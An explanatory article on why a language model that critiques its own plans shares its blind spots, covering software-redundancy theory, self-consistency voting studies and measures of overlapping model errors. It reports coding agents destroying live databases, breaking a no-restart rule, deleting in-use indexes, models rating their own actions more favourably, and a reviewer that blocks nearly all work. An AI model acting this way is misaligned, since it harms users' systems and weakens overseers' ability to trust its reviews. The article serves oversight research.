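# Correlated blind spots when one model both proposes and critiques a plan

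## What it means for one model to propose and critique a plan

In self-critique, a language model writes a plan, an answer or a piece of code, and the same model then looks for faults in it. Developers like the method because it is inexpensive and needs neither a second model nor a person. It is less useful the more the errors a model makes when writing overlap with the errors it misses when checking. The proposer is the model, or the run of a model, that writes the plan. The critic is the model, run or person that looks for faults in the plan or decides whether to accept it. A blind spot is a kind of error that a critic regularly misses. Two checkers have correlated errors when they go wrong on the same cases more often than they would if their errors were independent.

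Suppose a developer asks a coding agent, a language model that can run commands on a computer, to change the structure of a website's database (a migration). One step in the agent's plan needs a scratch database that the migration tool can erase and rebuild. The agent enters the address of the live site's database, mistaking it for a test copy. It then reviews the plan and approves it because the commands are valid, they are in the right order, and it believes the tool will erase only a test copy. The agent reasons correctly during the review, but from a false premise it carried over from planning.

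Something close to the first half of this happened in July 2026. In *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, Antipov (2026) retold a developer's account of letting Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, work directly on the live database of a personal project. The agent ran a command of Prisma, a tool that manages database structure, and named the live database as the "shadow" copy, which Prisma empties before it replays the project's migrations. The reset hit all 22 tables, and two of them vanished entirely because the migration files were out of date and had no entry for them. The incident shows the damage such a premise can cause, but Antipov mentions no review before the command ran, so it is unclear whether a second look by the same model would have stopped it.

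### The arrangements in use

In the simplest case, a model writes a plan and then a verdict on it in the same reply. The user can also ask for the verdict in a later turn. Either way, the proposer and critic use the same weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine a model's output), which were trained on the same data. The critic's input also includes the whole conversation, with the proposer's reasoning and any earlier claims, such as a statement that the database is a test copy. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of coding agents that review their own pull requests (proposed changes to a code base) and assistants that decide whether their own next action is safe. A check that uses no tool, answer key or other outside signal is called intrinsic self-critique.

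In fresh-context review, a model critiques a plan without seeing the conversation that produced it. *Cross-Context Review* (2026), a preprint by Song, describes a procedure in which a user and a model produce a document or program in one session, then give only the finished text to the model in a new session. The model checks the facts, looks for contradictions and omissions, and considers whether the work would function in its intended setting and how a reader might misread it. The findings are then used to revise the text. Anthropic recommends a similar step to users of its coding agent, Claude Code, in which a second run of the model sees the code change and the review criteria but not the reasoning that led to the change. The critic still has the same weights, though, and the text itself can pass on a bad premise, for example if the migration plan labels the live database "scratch".

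Whether the critic should also see the user's original request is a separate choice (Song, 2026, *When Does a Second Model Help?*). A critic that sees only the plan cannot check it against what the user wanted. It also cannot pick up a mistake the user made in the request.

Another approach, self-consistency, uses no critic. It samples one model many times on the same question and takes the most common answer. Users often read the share of samples that agree as a measure of confidence. Song describes the intuition that disagreement between independent samples signals unreliability, but agreement is a less dependable sign of reliability. In *PGAIBench and AAA* (2026), the database company PostgresAI tested AI models on running database clusters. Claude Fable 5.2 tied for the top score but broke an unstated no-restart rule in all five of its attempts at one task, so a vote over those attempts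 would have been unanimous.

A model family is the set of models from one developer that share a base model or training recipe. A critic from a different family than the proposer has different weights. GitHub introduced such a critic, Rubber Duck, into its command-line coding agent in April 2026, with a GPT model reviewing the work of a Claude model. The company argued that a model reviewing itself stays within the limits of its own training. In one of GitHub's examples, the critic noticed that a proposed job scheduler would start and exit at once without running any jobs. According to GitHub's *About the rubber duck agent*, the critique is best done after planning and before implementation, when changing course still takes little work. The critic can read the code base but not edit it. The main agent decides what to do with the feedback, so a proposer that holds a false premise can rely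 on that premise to dismiss a correct objection.

A person can also critique the plan. In Claude Code's plan mode, the model can read files but changes nothing until the user approves the plan. A human critic shares no weights with the proposer and may already know which database is live. But people tire of reviewing. According to Anthropic's guide, users faced with routine permission requests are just clicking through by the tenth approval.

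| Critic | Weights | Training data | Conversation | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same reply | Same | Same | All of it | Same |
| Later turn | Same | Same | All of it | Same, plus a request to review |
| Fresh context | Same | Same | None; only the plan | A review prompt, sometimes with the original request |
| Vote over samples | Same | Same | Same question, separate answers | Same |
| Another model family | Different | Partly the same, to an unknown extent | Usually only what the proposer or user passes on | A review prompt, often with the task |
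| Human | None | None, apart from common reading | Whatever the person chooses to read | The person's own idea of the goal |

The entry on training data for another model family is a guess that only the developers can check. Song also warns that using a different model does not guarantee different training data or uncorrelated errors.

Public code gives some idea of how common these arrangements are. In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) found 248,641 pull requests that AI agents had both written and reviewed. The author and a reviewer were the same product in 208,145 of them and different products in 45,269; some had both kinds of reviewer. A product can use different models, so the larger number is only a rough guide to how often a model reviews its own work. Human review is less common than AI review. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking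 For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) studied 33,596 agent-written pull requests in projects with at least 100 GitHub stars, a measure of popularity. About 61% had no review. Of those that were reviewed, 59% had only AI reviewers and 10% had only human reviewers.

### False acceptance and false rejection

A critic can err by passing a wrong plan, called a false acceptance, or by objecting to a right one, called a false rejection. The numbers below are invented and describe a proposer that gets 70 out of 100 plans right.

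| | Critic accepts | Critic rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan is right | 63 | 7 (false rejections) | 70 |
| Plan is wrong | 18 (false acceptances) | 12 | 30 |
| Total | 81 | 19 | 100 |

This critic reaches the correct verdict on 75 of the 100 plans, but it passes 18 of the 30 wrong ones. Using it reduces the share of wrong plans among those that go ahead from 30% to 22% (18 of 81), though it also sends back seven good plans.

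A critic can easily avoid either false acceptances or false rejections if the other error does not count. One that blocks everything, for example, never makes a false acceptance. Claude Haiku 5.5 came close to this when PostgresAI had separate models review database changes after a rehearsal on a copy. It overreacted to noise in the measurements and blocked almost everything. GLM-5.3 made the opposite error and passed a change that ran quickly and cleanly on a small table but would have locked the table dangerously in production. Prompts can also cause false rejections. Anthropic warns that a reviewer told to find gaps will usually report some, even in sound work. An experiment that reports only how many errors a critic found therefore omits how often it rejected sound work.

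Which error is worse depends on what each costs. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, write the value of a review comment in OpenAI's coding tool as

P(correct) × C(saved) − C(human verification) − P(incorrect) × C(false alarm),

where each C is a cost: the damage that a correct comment prevents, the time a person spends checking the comment, and the harm a wrong one does. They deliberately let the deployed reviewer miss more real faults in return for fewer false alarms, since programmers ignore a noisy tool. For the automated checks that they use while training a code-writing model they prefer the opposite balance. A command that can erase a database calls for the opposite balance as well, since a false rejection there costs a few minutes.

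### Why checking looks easier than producing

People expected self-critique to work because recognising a good answer is often easier than finding one. For example, multiplying two numbers is quick, but recovering them from their product can be very slow. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) call this a computational gap in *The Future of Facts* and describe two others. The factual gap is between answering "What is the capital of France?" and confirming that it is Paris, and the aesthetic gap is between writing good prose and recognising it. When they trained models from four open families on invented facts, the models learned to confirm a fact before they could state it.

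*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) offers a similar intuition for multi-step reasoning, that the proposer must find a whole chain of valid deductions while the critic only has to check a given chain. Trębacz and colleagues make the same point about code, where writing a correct change can take a broad search but refuting a bad one may take only a few well-aimed checks. Their generator and reviewer are the same underlying model, and with a small fraction of the generator's compute, the reviewer still found a large share of the serious faults that people had already confirmed. But it found fewer of them in model-written code than in human code, and its performance on model-written code fell faster as compute was reduced. The two bodies of code may differ in difficulty, so this is only a hint of a shared blind spot.

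*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) states that studies usually find checking an answer easier than producing one, and that best-of-n methods, in which a model produces several answers and a checker picks one, are based on this premise. It also cites a contrary result, in which models were better at writing test oracles (the parts of software tests that decide between pass and fail) than at identifying which of the oracles they were shown were correct.

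How reassuring the usual finding is depends on how it is measured. Davidson and colleagues subtract a model's accuracy at answering from its accuracy at judging its own answers. For the 100 plans above, this gives 75 − 70 = 5 points in favour of checking. The 63 correct acceptances count towards both figures and cancel, leaving the 12 wrong plans rejected minus the 7 right plans rejected. The gap is therefore positive whenever the critic rejects more wrong plans than right ones, even if, as here, it passes 60% of the wrong plans. The same caution applies to *Hard2Verify* (2025), where three models checked their own solutions to hard mathematics problems and, on nearly all problems, judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. A checker that approved every step would have exactly matched the writing score, so the models must have caught some of their errors to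 beat it, but they need not have caught most.

The expectation is reasonable when the plan, together with whatever the critic can look up or run, contains enough to expose the fault, as with steps in the wrong order or a sum that does not add up. It is much less reasonable when the plan rests on a fact about the world that appears nowhere in it, such as which database serves the live site. Omissions are also difficult. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* separates judging an existing object from producing a full specification from scratch. If a plan lacks a backup step, the critic has no object to judge and has to come up with the step, the same task the proposer had. Outdated facts are another problem. When Davidson and colleagues retrained their models on a changed answer, the models gave the new answer if asked but still confirmed the old one as well. A critic in that state would approve a plan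 built on the old fact.

### Missing knowledge and unused knowledge

A model may miss its own error because it lacks the knowledge that would expose it. Postgres, the database system in PostgresAI's tests, counts the use of an index (a lookup structure that speeds up queries) separately on each server. An index that looks idle on the main server may therefore be heavily used on a replica. A model that doesn't know this will plan to delete the "unused" index and then approve the plan. Neither a new session nor a sterner prompt supplies the missing fact, so the model needs to look it up, run a test, or get it from a critic who knows it.

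The model may also have the knowledge but not apply it to its own work. It would answer correctly if asked how Postgres counts index use, but it doesn't use that fact when planning or reviewing. It may be relying on a different premise accepted earlier in the conversation, or it may show self-attribution bias, the tendency Khullar and colleagues found for models to rate an action more favourably when the conversation presents it as their own. In either case, changing the context or prompt could be enough for the review to catch the error. In PostgresAI's tests, Grok 4.7 crippled a replica by deleting indexes that looked unused, but the deletion alone does not show which explanation is right.

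The training experiments of Davidson and colleagues help show when each of the two cases applies. A model trained on very little data about a fact could neither state nor confirm it, so self-critique has no knowledge of the fact to draw on. With somewhat more data, the model could confirm the fact but not state it, and this is when a second look can help most. If a model can do both and still gets the fact wrong in a plan, it more likely failed to use knowledge it had.

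An agent's account of its own mistake doesn't settle whether it lacked the relevant knowledge or failed to use it. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* covers an April 2026 case in which the agent wrote that it had guessed instead of verifying. The agent wrote this after seeing the damage, so it may be a plausible story rather than a record of what went wrong. Controlled experiments give better evidence because they hold the error fixed while varying the apparent author, the visible conversation, or the wording of the request. A model that catches the error in one setting but misses it in another had the knowledge and failed to use it. If it misses the error in every setting, it more likely lacks the knowledge, though an untried prompt might still bring the knowledge out.

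## Why a second check may fail together with the first

Suppose a proposer gets 20% of its plans wrong, and a critic misses 20% of errors planted evenly across all kinds of task. The two are independent if learning that the proposer got a plan wrong does not change the probability that the critic will miss the error. In that case, the critic will also miss 20% of the proposer's own errors, so 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of plans will be both wrong and accepted. Another independent critic of the same quality would reduce this to 0.8%. The argument for adding checks depends largely on being able to multiply error rates in this way.

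Software engineers multiplied failure probabilities in the same way long before language models existed. In N-version programming, a method from the 1970s, separate teams write programs from one specification, and the system runs them all and uses the majority output. Self-critique differs in that the critic judges an existing answer instead of producing its own, but the same mathematics applies if passing a wrong plan counts as a failure by the critic.

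### Tasks that differ in difficulty

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed that developing programs separately does not make their failures independent. In the paper's model, θ(x) is the probability that a program picked at random from all the programs that programmers might write fails on input x. For self-critique, x is a planning task and θ(x) is the probability that a run of the AI model gets it wrong.

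Take a single task. The proposer errs with probability θ(x). A separate run of the model then reviews the plan, sharing no randomness with the run that wrote it. Assume for now that this critic misses an error with the same probability θ(x). The chance that both fail on this task is θ(x)², and the average over all tasks is

P(wrong and accepted) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

Multiplying the average error rates of two runs gives E[θ]², where θ is the probability of failure on a given task. The actual probability that both fail is higher by the variance of θ, which is zero only if every task is equally hard. Two runs can therefore be independent on each task and still have correlated failures across tasks, because a failure by the proposer is evidence that the task was hard. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under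 another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.26 instead of 0.25.

The excess can be much larger. If θ is 0.05 on the 80% of tasks that are easy and 0.8 on the 20% that are hard, the mean is still 0.20, but the joint failure rate is 0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.13, more than three times the 0.04 expected if failures were independent. Out of 1,000 plans, 200 are wrong, 160 of them on hard tasks. The critic misses 128 of those 160 errors and two of the 40 on easy tasks. It misses 65% of the proposer's errors overall, though it would miss only 20% of errors planted evenly across tasks. A critic can therefore perform far better on a benchmark with planted errors than on its own model's work.

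Shared failures can be a problem even when the error rate is low. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's invented examples, a single program fails on two inputs in 10,000. If such programs failed independently, a vote among five would improve reliability by more than five orders of magnitude, enough to get below one failure in a billion. In the example, the vote improves it by only about two orders of magnitude, and getting below one failure in a billion takes 17 programs.

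Voting can also make things worse. If most programs fail on an input, adding more programs to the vote makes it more likely to fail on that input. The same applies to self-consistency when the wrong samples agree, as they must on a yes-or-no question. In the example above, one sample is wrong 20% of the time, a vote of three 18.5%, and a vote of five 18.9%. With very large votes, the error rate returns to 20%, because voting removes nearly all errors on easy tasks but makes errors on hard tasks almost certain.

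The calculation depends on the critic missing an error exactly as often as the proposer makes one, which is a simplification because a plan can be easier or harder to check than to write. The calculation also fits fresh-context review better than review in the same conversation. A critic that reads the proposer's reasoning may adopt its false premise. The two runs are then no longer independent even on a single task, and the joint failure rate can exceed 13%.

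### Critics that find different tasks hard

Littlewood and Miller dropped the requirement that both sides have the same weaknesses. In *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989), they considered programs that come from different development methods, A and B, each with its own difficulty function. Joint failure is then

E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

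Covariance measures how much the two difficulties rise and fall together. Unlike a variance, it can be negative, so two methods can in principle fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose the proposer from the example is paired with a different critic, which misses errors with probability 0.15 on easy tasks and 0.4 on hard ones. Its average miss rate across tasks is also 0.20. The probability that both fail is 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.07, so the critic misses 35% of the proposer's errors. It does worse than the original critic on easy tasks, but its improvement on hard tasks is much larger, and most of the errors occur there. The table compares it with other critics for the same 1,000 plans.

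| Critic | Chance of missing an error (easy, hard) | Missed on easy tasks, of 40 | Missed on hard tasks, of 160 | Missed in total, of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 0.05, 0.80 | 2 | 128 | 130 |
| Different critic | 0.15, 0.40 | 6 | 64 | 70 |
| Equally good everywhere | 0.20, 0.20 | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| Opposite weaknesses | 0.25, 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Coin toss | 0.50, 0.50 | 20 | 80 | 100 |

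However, mixing methods is not always best. If the different critic's model also wrote the plans, and made errors as often as it missed them, joint failure would be 0.8 × 0.15² + 0.2 × 0.4² = 0.05. The mixed pair's joint failure is higher, at 0.07, because difficulty varies less between tasks for this model. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) similarly argue in *Modelling software design diversity* that pairing a program with a very different but less reliable one can be worse than using two programs from the better method. They also warn that nobody knows the difficulty functions in a real project, so engineers have to measure the dependence between failures instead of assuming that failures are independent.

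The coin toss in the table is independent of the proposer and misses fewer errors than the same-model critic, but it is useless because it also rejects half of the 800 right plans. It accepts 400 right plans and 100 wrong ones, so the share of wrong plans stays at 20%. If the same-model critic accepts 90% of right plans, it passes 720 right plans and 130 wrong ones, which lowers the share to about 15%. A critic with heavily correlated errors can therefore be more useful than one with uncorrelated errors. An acceptance is evidence that a plan is right only if the critic accepts right plans more often than wrong ones, and the strength of that evidence is the ratio of the two rates. The ratio is about 1.4 (0.90/0.65) for the same-model critic and 1 for the coin.

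### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Eckhardt and Lee had no data on how difficulty varies in practice. Knight and Leveson published the best-known experiment on the question in 1986, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Engineers were already using multi-version programming in critical systems. The Airbus A310, for example, had two programs for controlling its slats and flaps.

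Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 programs from a single specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other, and they accepted a program only after it had passed 200 random tests. They used different tests for each program because a common set might have filtered out shared faults. They then ran all 27 on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had been through several million tests.

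Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But 1,255 inputs caused at least two programs to fail together, and two of those inputs caused eight to fail.

To test independence, Knight and Leveson started from each program's own failure rate, pᵢ. If failures are independent, the probability that no program fails on an input is P₀ = ∏(1 − pᵢ). A similar sum gives P₁, the probability that exactly one fails, and the probability of a coincident failure is P = 1 − P₀ − P₁. Over n inputs this predicts nP coincident failures, which comes to about 127 according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a post on a software engineering blog. The test statistic compares the prediction with the observed count K:

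z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1 − P)).

A value above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level. The experiment gave 100.51.

Contact between classmates is an unlikely explanation for the shared faults, since they all involved programs from both universities. Some of these faults were the same mistake. For example, more than one student tested whether three points lie on a straight line by checking for an angle of zero, and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also counts. One program with this fault failed on 231 inputs, and another failed on 37, all of them among those 231.

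Programs that share a mistake do not always fail on the same inputs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases. This mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but two or more of the programs failed together on only eight inputs. Conversely, faults that looked unrelated, in different parts of different programs, produced failures on the same inputs. A critic may likewise miss an error without sharing the misconception behind it, because the task is hard in more than one way.

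About half of the faults occurred in two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone. They also suggested that compilers and tests may tend to catch the faults peculiar to one programmer, so the common ones survive. If that also holds for plans, the errors left after automated tests will include a larger share that the critic is bad at finding.

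The result led to a long dispute with Algirdas Avizienis, one of the originators of N-version programming, and three of his former students. They argued that the programs came from a casual classroom process and that a rigorous one would have removed most of the faults. They also cited their own experiment with six programs, in which the 82 faults removed before acceptance included only one identical pair.

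Knight and Leveson answered their critics in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Their programs failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, lower than any rate their critics had published, though they conceded that one of those comparisons might be unfair because the inputs may have been chosen for difficulty. More importantly, independence concerns whether programs fail on the same inputs, so counting identical faults does not test it. They found no such test in the critics' papers. Meanwhile, a NASA-led group that included one of the critics had run 20 programs on 921,000 inputs and also rejected independence.

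Knight and Leveson had the stronger argument on the narrow question of independence. They limited their conclusion to one small problem and did not say that redundancy was useless. Votes among three of their programs failed on an average of only 0.004% of inputs, less than a tenth of the single-program rate. But Littlewood and colleagues point out that some groups of three were less reliable than some single programs.

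Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave the original specification to AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). The 48 programs that passed the acceptance test had 429 coincident failures on a million inputs, when about 115 would be expected if they failed independently. Many of the faulty programs computed the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle containing them. Voting again reduced failures, from an average of 387 for one program to 131 for three. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), a broader comparison of twelve models, also found far more shared failures than would be expected under independence, especially between programs from the same model.

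### What repeated critique can add

A user who doubts a critic's verdict can run the critic again. The preprint *Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs* (Brilliant, 2026) derives an upper limit on what any number of repetitions can contribute. It states this limit in terms of mutual information, I(X; Y), the average number of bits by which learning Y reduces uncertainty about X.

Let T be whether the plan is correct and A₁, …, A_k the verdicts of k critiques. Let Z be a state that all the critiques share, such as a misconception or a kind of task the model handles badly. Assume that for anyone who knows Z, the verdicts taken together carry no further information about T. Then

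I(T; A₁, …, A_k) ≤ I(T; Z).

Together, the verdicts and Z carry I(T; Z) of information about T, because by assumption the verdicts add nothing once Z is known. The verdicts alone cannot carry more than the verdicts and Z together, so they carry at most I(T; Z). (Brilliant conditions each term on the proposer's output, but the argument is the same.) This bound does not depend on k, so it is the same for a hundred critiques as for one.

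The main practical danger is false confidence. Suppose the critic accepts 90% of correct plans and 65% of wrong ones, and the proposer is right 80% of the time. A user who treats five acceptances of a plan as independent evidence will conclude that it is 95% likely to be correct. If the critic just repeats its first verdict, the other four acceptances add no evidence, and the correct figure is 85%.

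The ceiling is not necessarily low. In the running example, let Z be whether a task is easy or hard. Knowing Z removes 0.35 of the 0.72 bits of uncertainty about correctness. A critic that could recognise hard tasks, and simply rejected every plan for them, would satisfy the assumption exactly and catch 160 of the 200 errors, while rejecting 40 correct plans. Brilliant accepts that the inequality does not show self-critique to be weak unless I(T; Z) is also shown to be small.

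Later rounds can still add information under the bound. If each critique is a noisy reading of Z, several together give more information about Z than one does, up to the ceiling. An earlier version of *Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs*, from February 2026, stated that repeated acceptances carry no more information than a single evaluation, which does not follow. It also assumed only that each verdict, taken separately, is uninformative once Z is known, which is too weak. For example, if one verdict is a coin toss and another matches it when the plan is right and differs when the plan is wrong, each is uninformative alone, but together they reveal whether the plan is right. The April version corrects this by assuming that all the verdicts taken together are uninformative once Z is known.

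Even the corrected assumption is strong. It requires that, among tasks with the same Z and for the same proposed answer, the critic is no more likely to accept a right plan than a wrong one. The same-model critic in the running example does not meet this requirement if Z is only task difficulty. It catches 95% of errors on easy tasks, so unless it rejects nearly everything, its verdict depends on whether the plan is correct. Repeating the review then keeps helping, though slowly. If the runs are independent on a given task, the share of errors that every critic misses falls from 65% with one critic to 51% with two and 41% with three. Under independence across tasks, three critics would all miss only 0.8% of errors.

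Adding more information to Z could make the assumption hold. But if Z includes the entire task, then Z and the plan together determine whether the plan is correct, and the ceiling rises to the full original uncertainty. The bound is then true but uninformative. To be useful, Z must come from a source other than the failures it is meant to explain. Brilliant suggests an existing list of 17 error categories, drawn from the behaviour of 83 models, and describes finding a suitable Z as the main open problem. The preprint does not measure whether any deployed model meets the assumption.

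A different theory of repeated self-correction also arrives at a ceiling. Yang, Zhang and colleagues, in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, give the accuracy after t rounds of revision as

Acc_t = Upp − αᵗ(Upp − Acc₀),

where Acc₀ is the initial accuracy and Upp the level that accuracy approaches. One way to get this formula is to suppose that each round keeps a right answer with one fixed probability and repairs a wrong answer with another. With 95% and 20%, for example, α is 0.75, and a model that starts at 70% accuracy reaches 72.5% after one round and approaches 80%. At that point it spoils as many right answers as it repairs. The limit here comes from false rejections as well as missed errors, which the information bound does not separate. But a fixed repair rate treats all wrong answers as equally easy to fix, and the errors that survive several rounds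 are likely to be the hard ones.

The information bound fits best where the model lacks the knowledge that would expose the error. In the Postgres example, if a model does not know how the database counts index use, ten of its reviews will be no better than one at telling an unused index from a busy one. A critic that looks up the count on each server is not subject to the bound, because its judgment depends on something outside the shared state. The same may be true of a critic that can check a plan piece by piece. The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes* found that self-correction by prompting alone is effective on tasks whose answers break into separate parts, but found no reliable evidence that it works on tasks in general. Brilliant also recommends fresh-context review, but only as a rule of thumb. It may help a model use knowledge it already has, but the theory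 does not guarantee that the critic's blind spots will change.

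## Wrong answers shared between samples and between models

The effects described by the theory depend on how much errors overlap, which has to be measured. Most of the data come from benchmarks, which are sets of questions with an answer key. Researchers have recorded the answers of hundreds of models to the same questions, so they can count how often a second sample or a second model gives the same wrong answer as the first. In most of these studies no model reviews another's work, so the results bear most directly on a critic that checks an answer by working it out again.

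### One model sampled many times

Self-consistency, a vote over repeated samples, is useful only if the samples can differ. The temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each word, must therefore be above zero. The vote counts only the final answers, not the reasoning behind them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an early result on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Google's PaLM-540B got 56.5% right with one sample and 74.4% with a vote over 40.

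A vote can be right even when most samples are wrong. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and spreads the other 70% evenly over ten wrong answers, each wrong answer gets 7%, and a vote over many samples will almost always be right. If 40% of the samples instead misread the problem the same way and give the same wrong answer, the vote will almost always be wrong. Voting removes slips that lead to different wrong answers, such as a minus sign dropped in a different place each time, but not a mistake that the largest group of samples shares.

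Some mistakes recur in nearly every sample. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024), OpenAI's GPT-4o answered nine multiple-choice reading questions 1,200 times each, with the options in random order and without the passages that the questions were about. The model often had little information to work from, but on three of the questions it chose the same wrong option more than 99% of the time. A model may therefore answer consistently even when it lacks the relevant knowledge.

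In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an error self-consistent if the model's answer at temperature zero is wrong and 15 further samples all match it in meaning. They tested nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on trivia and science questions with free-text answers. The larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors as the small models, or slightly more. A larger share of their errors was therefore of the kind that a vote among samples cannot correct.

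Why samples fail together is clearest in a study of rough numerical estimates, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026). The errors of two samples from one model had a correlation of 0.906 across questions. After the researchers subtracted the average error for each question and run, the correlation was close to zero. This is the pattern that Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts when tasks differ in difficulty. If errors have a pairwise correlation r, averaging N estimates reduces error only as much as averaging

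N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

independent ones would. With r = 0.906, 30 samples are worth about 1.1.

### Agreement as a sign of correctness

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested how well agreement between samples predicts a right answer, using data collected by 53 students in a graduate computer science course. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, and AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Each student compared two models, or two prompts for one model, and drew 50 samples per question with each. The resulting 265,000 samples covered 394 questions and all came from OpenAI's gpt-4.1 and its smaller versions, mini and nano.

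For each combination of model, prompt and benchmark, Ding calculated the rank correlation between the share of samples that agreed and whether the majority answer was right. All twelve correlations were positive, but they ranged only from 0.20, for gpt-4.1 on GPQA, to 0.59. Each entry in the data is one runner's 50 samples on one question. At least 80% of gpt-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of its GPQA entries, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. The much smaller nano was wrong slightly more often, in 50% of its high-agreement entries, but only half of its entries reached that level of agreement. For mini, the error rate in high-agreement entries fell from 39% to 28% when the prompt asked it to reason step by step.

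On 28% of the GPQA questions, gpt-4.1 was confidently wrong for every runner who tried the question, so these errors were not just bad luck in one set of samples. However, an average of only 2.5 runners tried each question in each condition, so "every runner" often means two or three people.

The study is limited by its use of 2025 models, which did not have the built-in reasoning of later ones. The students also wrote their own prompts, may have shared code, and did not record which version of each model they used. Ding repeated part of the comparison on 48 questions with fixed versions and a single prompt, and the main pattern held. Average agreement was 0.89 for gpt-4.1 and 0.82 for mini, yet both got 48% of the questions right.

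Other work from 2026 also finds that agreement is a weak signal of correctness. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026), Bahuguna tested two small models, Qwen and Llama, on hard science questions. Qwen's highest-agreement answers were right 52.5% of the time. Llama's were right 28.6% of the time, less often than its low-agreement answers. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.61 to 0.85 for agreement. AUROC here is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher agreement than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

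### Newer models and models that reason

Ding also ran a small check on three Claude models, drawing ten samples on each of 48 GPQA questions. When at least 80% of the samples agreed, the majority answer was wrong 43% of the time for Haiku 4.5, 20% for Sonnet 4.6 and 36% for Opus 4.7. Opus, the largest, reached that level of agreement most often (on 88% of questions) but was less accurate than Sonnet. Ding could not control the sampling temperature, and the ranking of the three models is uncertain with so few questions.

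Voting can correct little when models are already very accurate. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026), GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each correctly answered about 98% or 99% of 1,037 law school admission questions with a single sample. Taking five samples made no meaningful difference, and the remaining errors typically appeared in all five.

On other tests, models still make many errors in some runs but not in others. On *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 74.3% for accuracy but 16.3 points lower for consistency between runs. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) put 100 difficult questions to several models 20 times each. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 44 of them at least once but was right in only 15% of all runs, so even on those 44 it was wrong about two times in three. GPT-5.5 solved 75 and was right in 52% of runs. A second attempt at such a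 question has a good chance of differing from the first. A vote among several attempts would find the right answer only if the wrong answers were spread out enough that none came up more often than the right one.

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, and they usually also differ from other models in size and training. Althoubi removed these differences in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) by using two Qwen3 models whose reasoning can be switched on or off without changing the weights. Each answered every question eight times. For a question with n wrong samples, of which nₐ gave the wrong answer a, the probability that two wrong samples match is

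C = Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1)).

The table gives the average of C for the smaller model, Qwen3-8B.

| Benchmark | Form of the answer | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | Whole number, 0 to 999 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| AMC | Open-ended mathematics | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| MATH-500 | Open-ended mathematics | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| GPQA Diamond | Four options | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| MMLU-Pro | Up to ten options | 0.60 | 0.75 |

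In all ten comparisons (two models on five benchmarks), wrong answers matched more often with reasoning on than with it off. Reasoning also made the models more accurate, so the two modes failed on different sets of questions. When Althoubi compared the modes only on questions that both got wrong at least twice, the result held in all nine comparisons with enough questions.

Reasoning removed many errors, but those that remained were more alike. The share of questions on which fewer than half of the samples were right fell from 37% to 14%. If plans behave the same way, a user of a reasoning model will see fewer wrong plans, but when a plan is wrong, a second run will more often repeat the error.

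### How to measure overlap between two models

Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right, so their overall agreement is a poor measure of how similar their errors are. The same-wrong-answer rate avoids this problem by taking only the questions both models got wrong and measuring how often they chose the same wrong answer. On questions with four options, two models that pick among the wrong answers at random will match a third of the time.

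Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a different measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA). It keeps all the questions and corrects for accuracy:

CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

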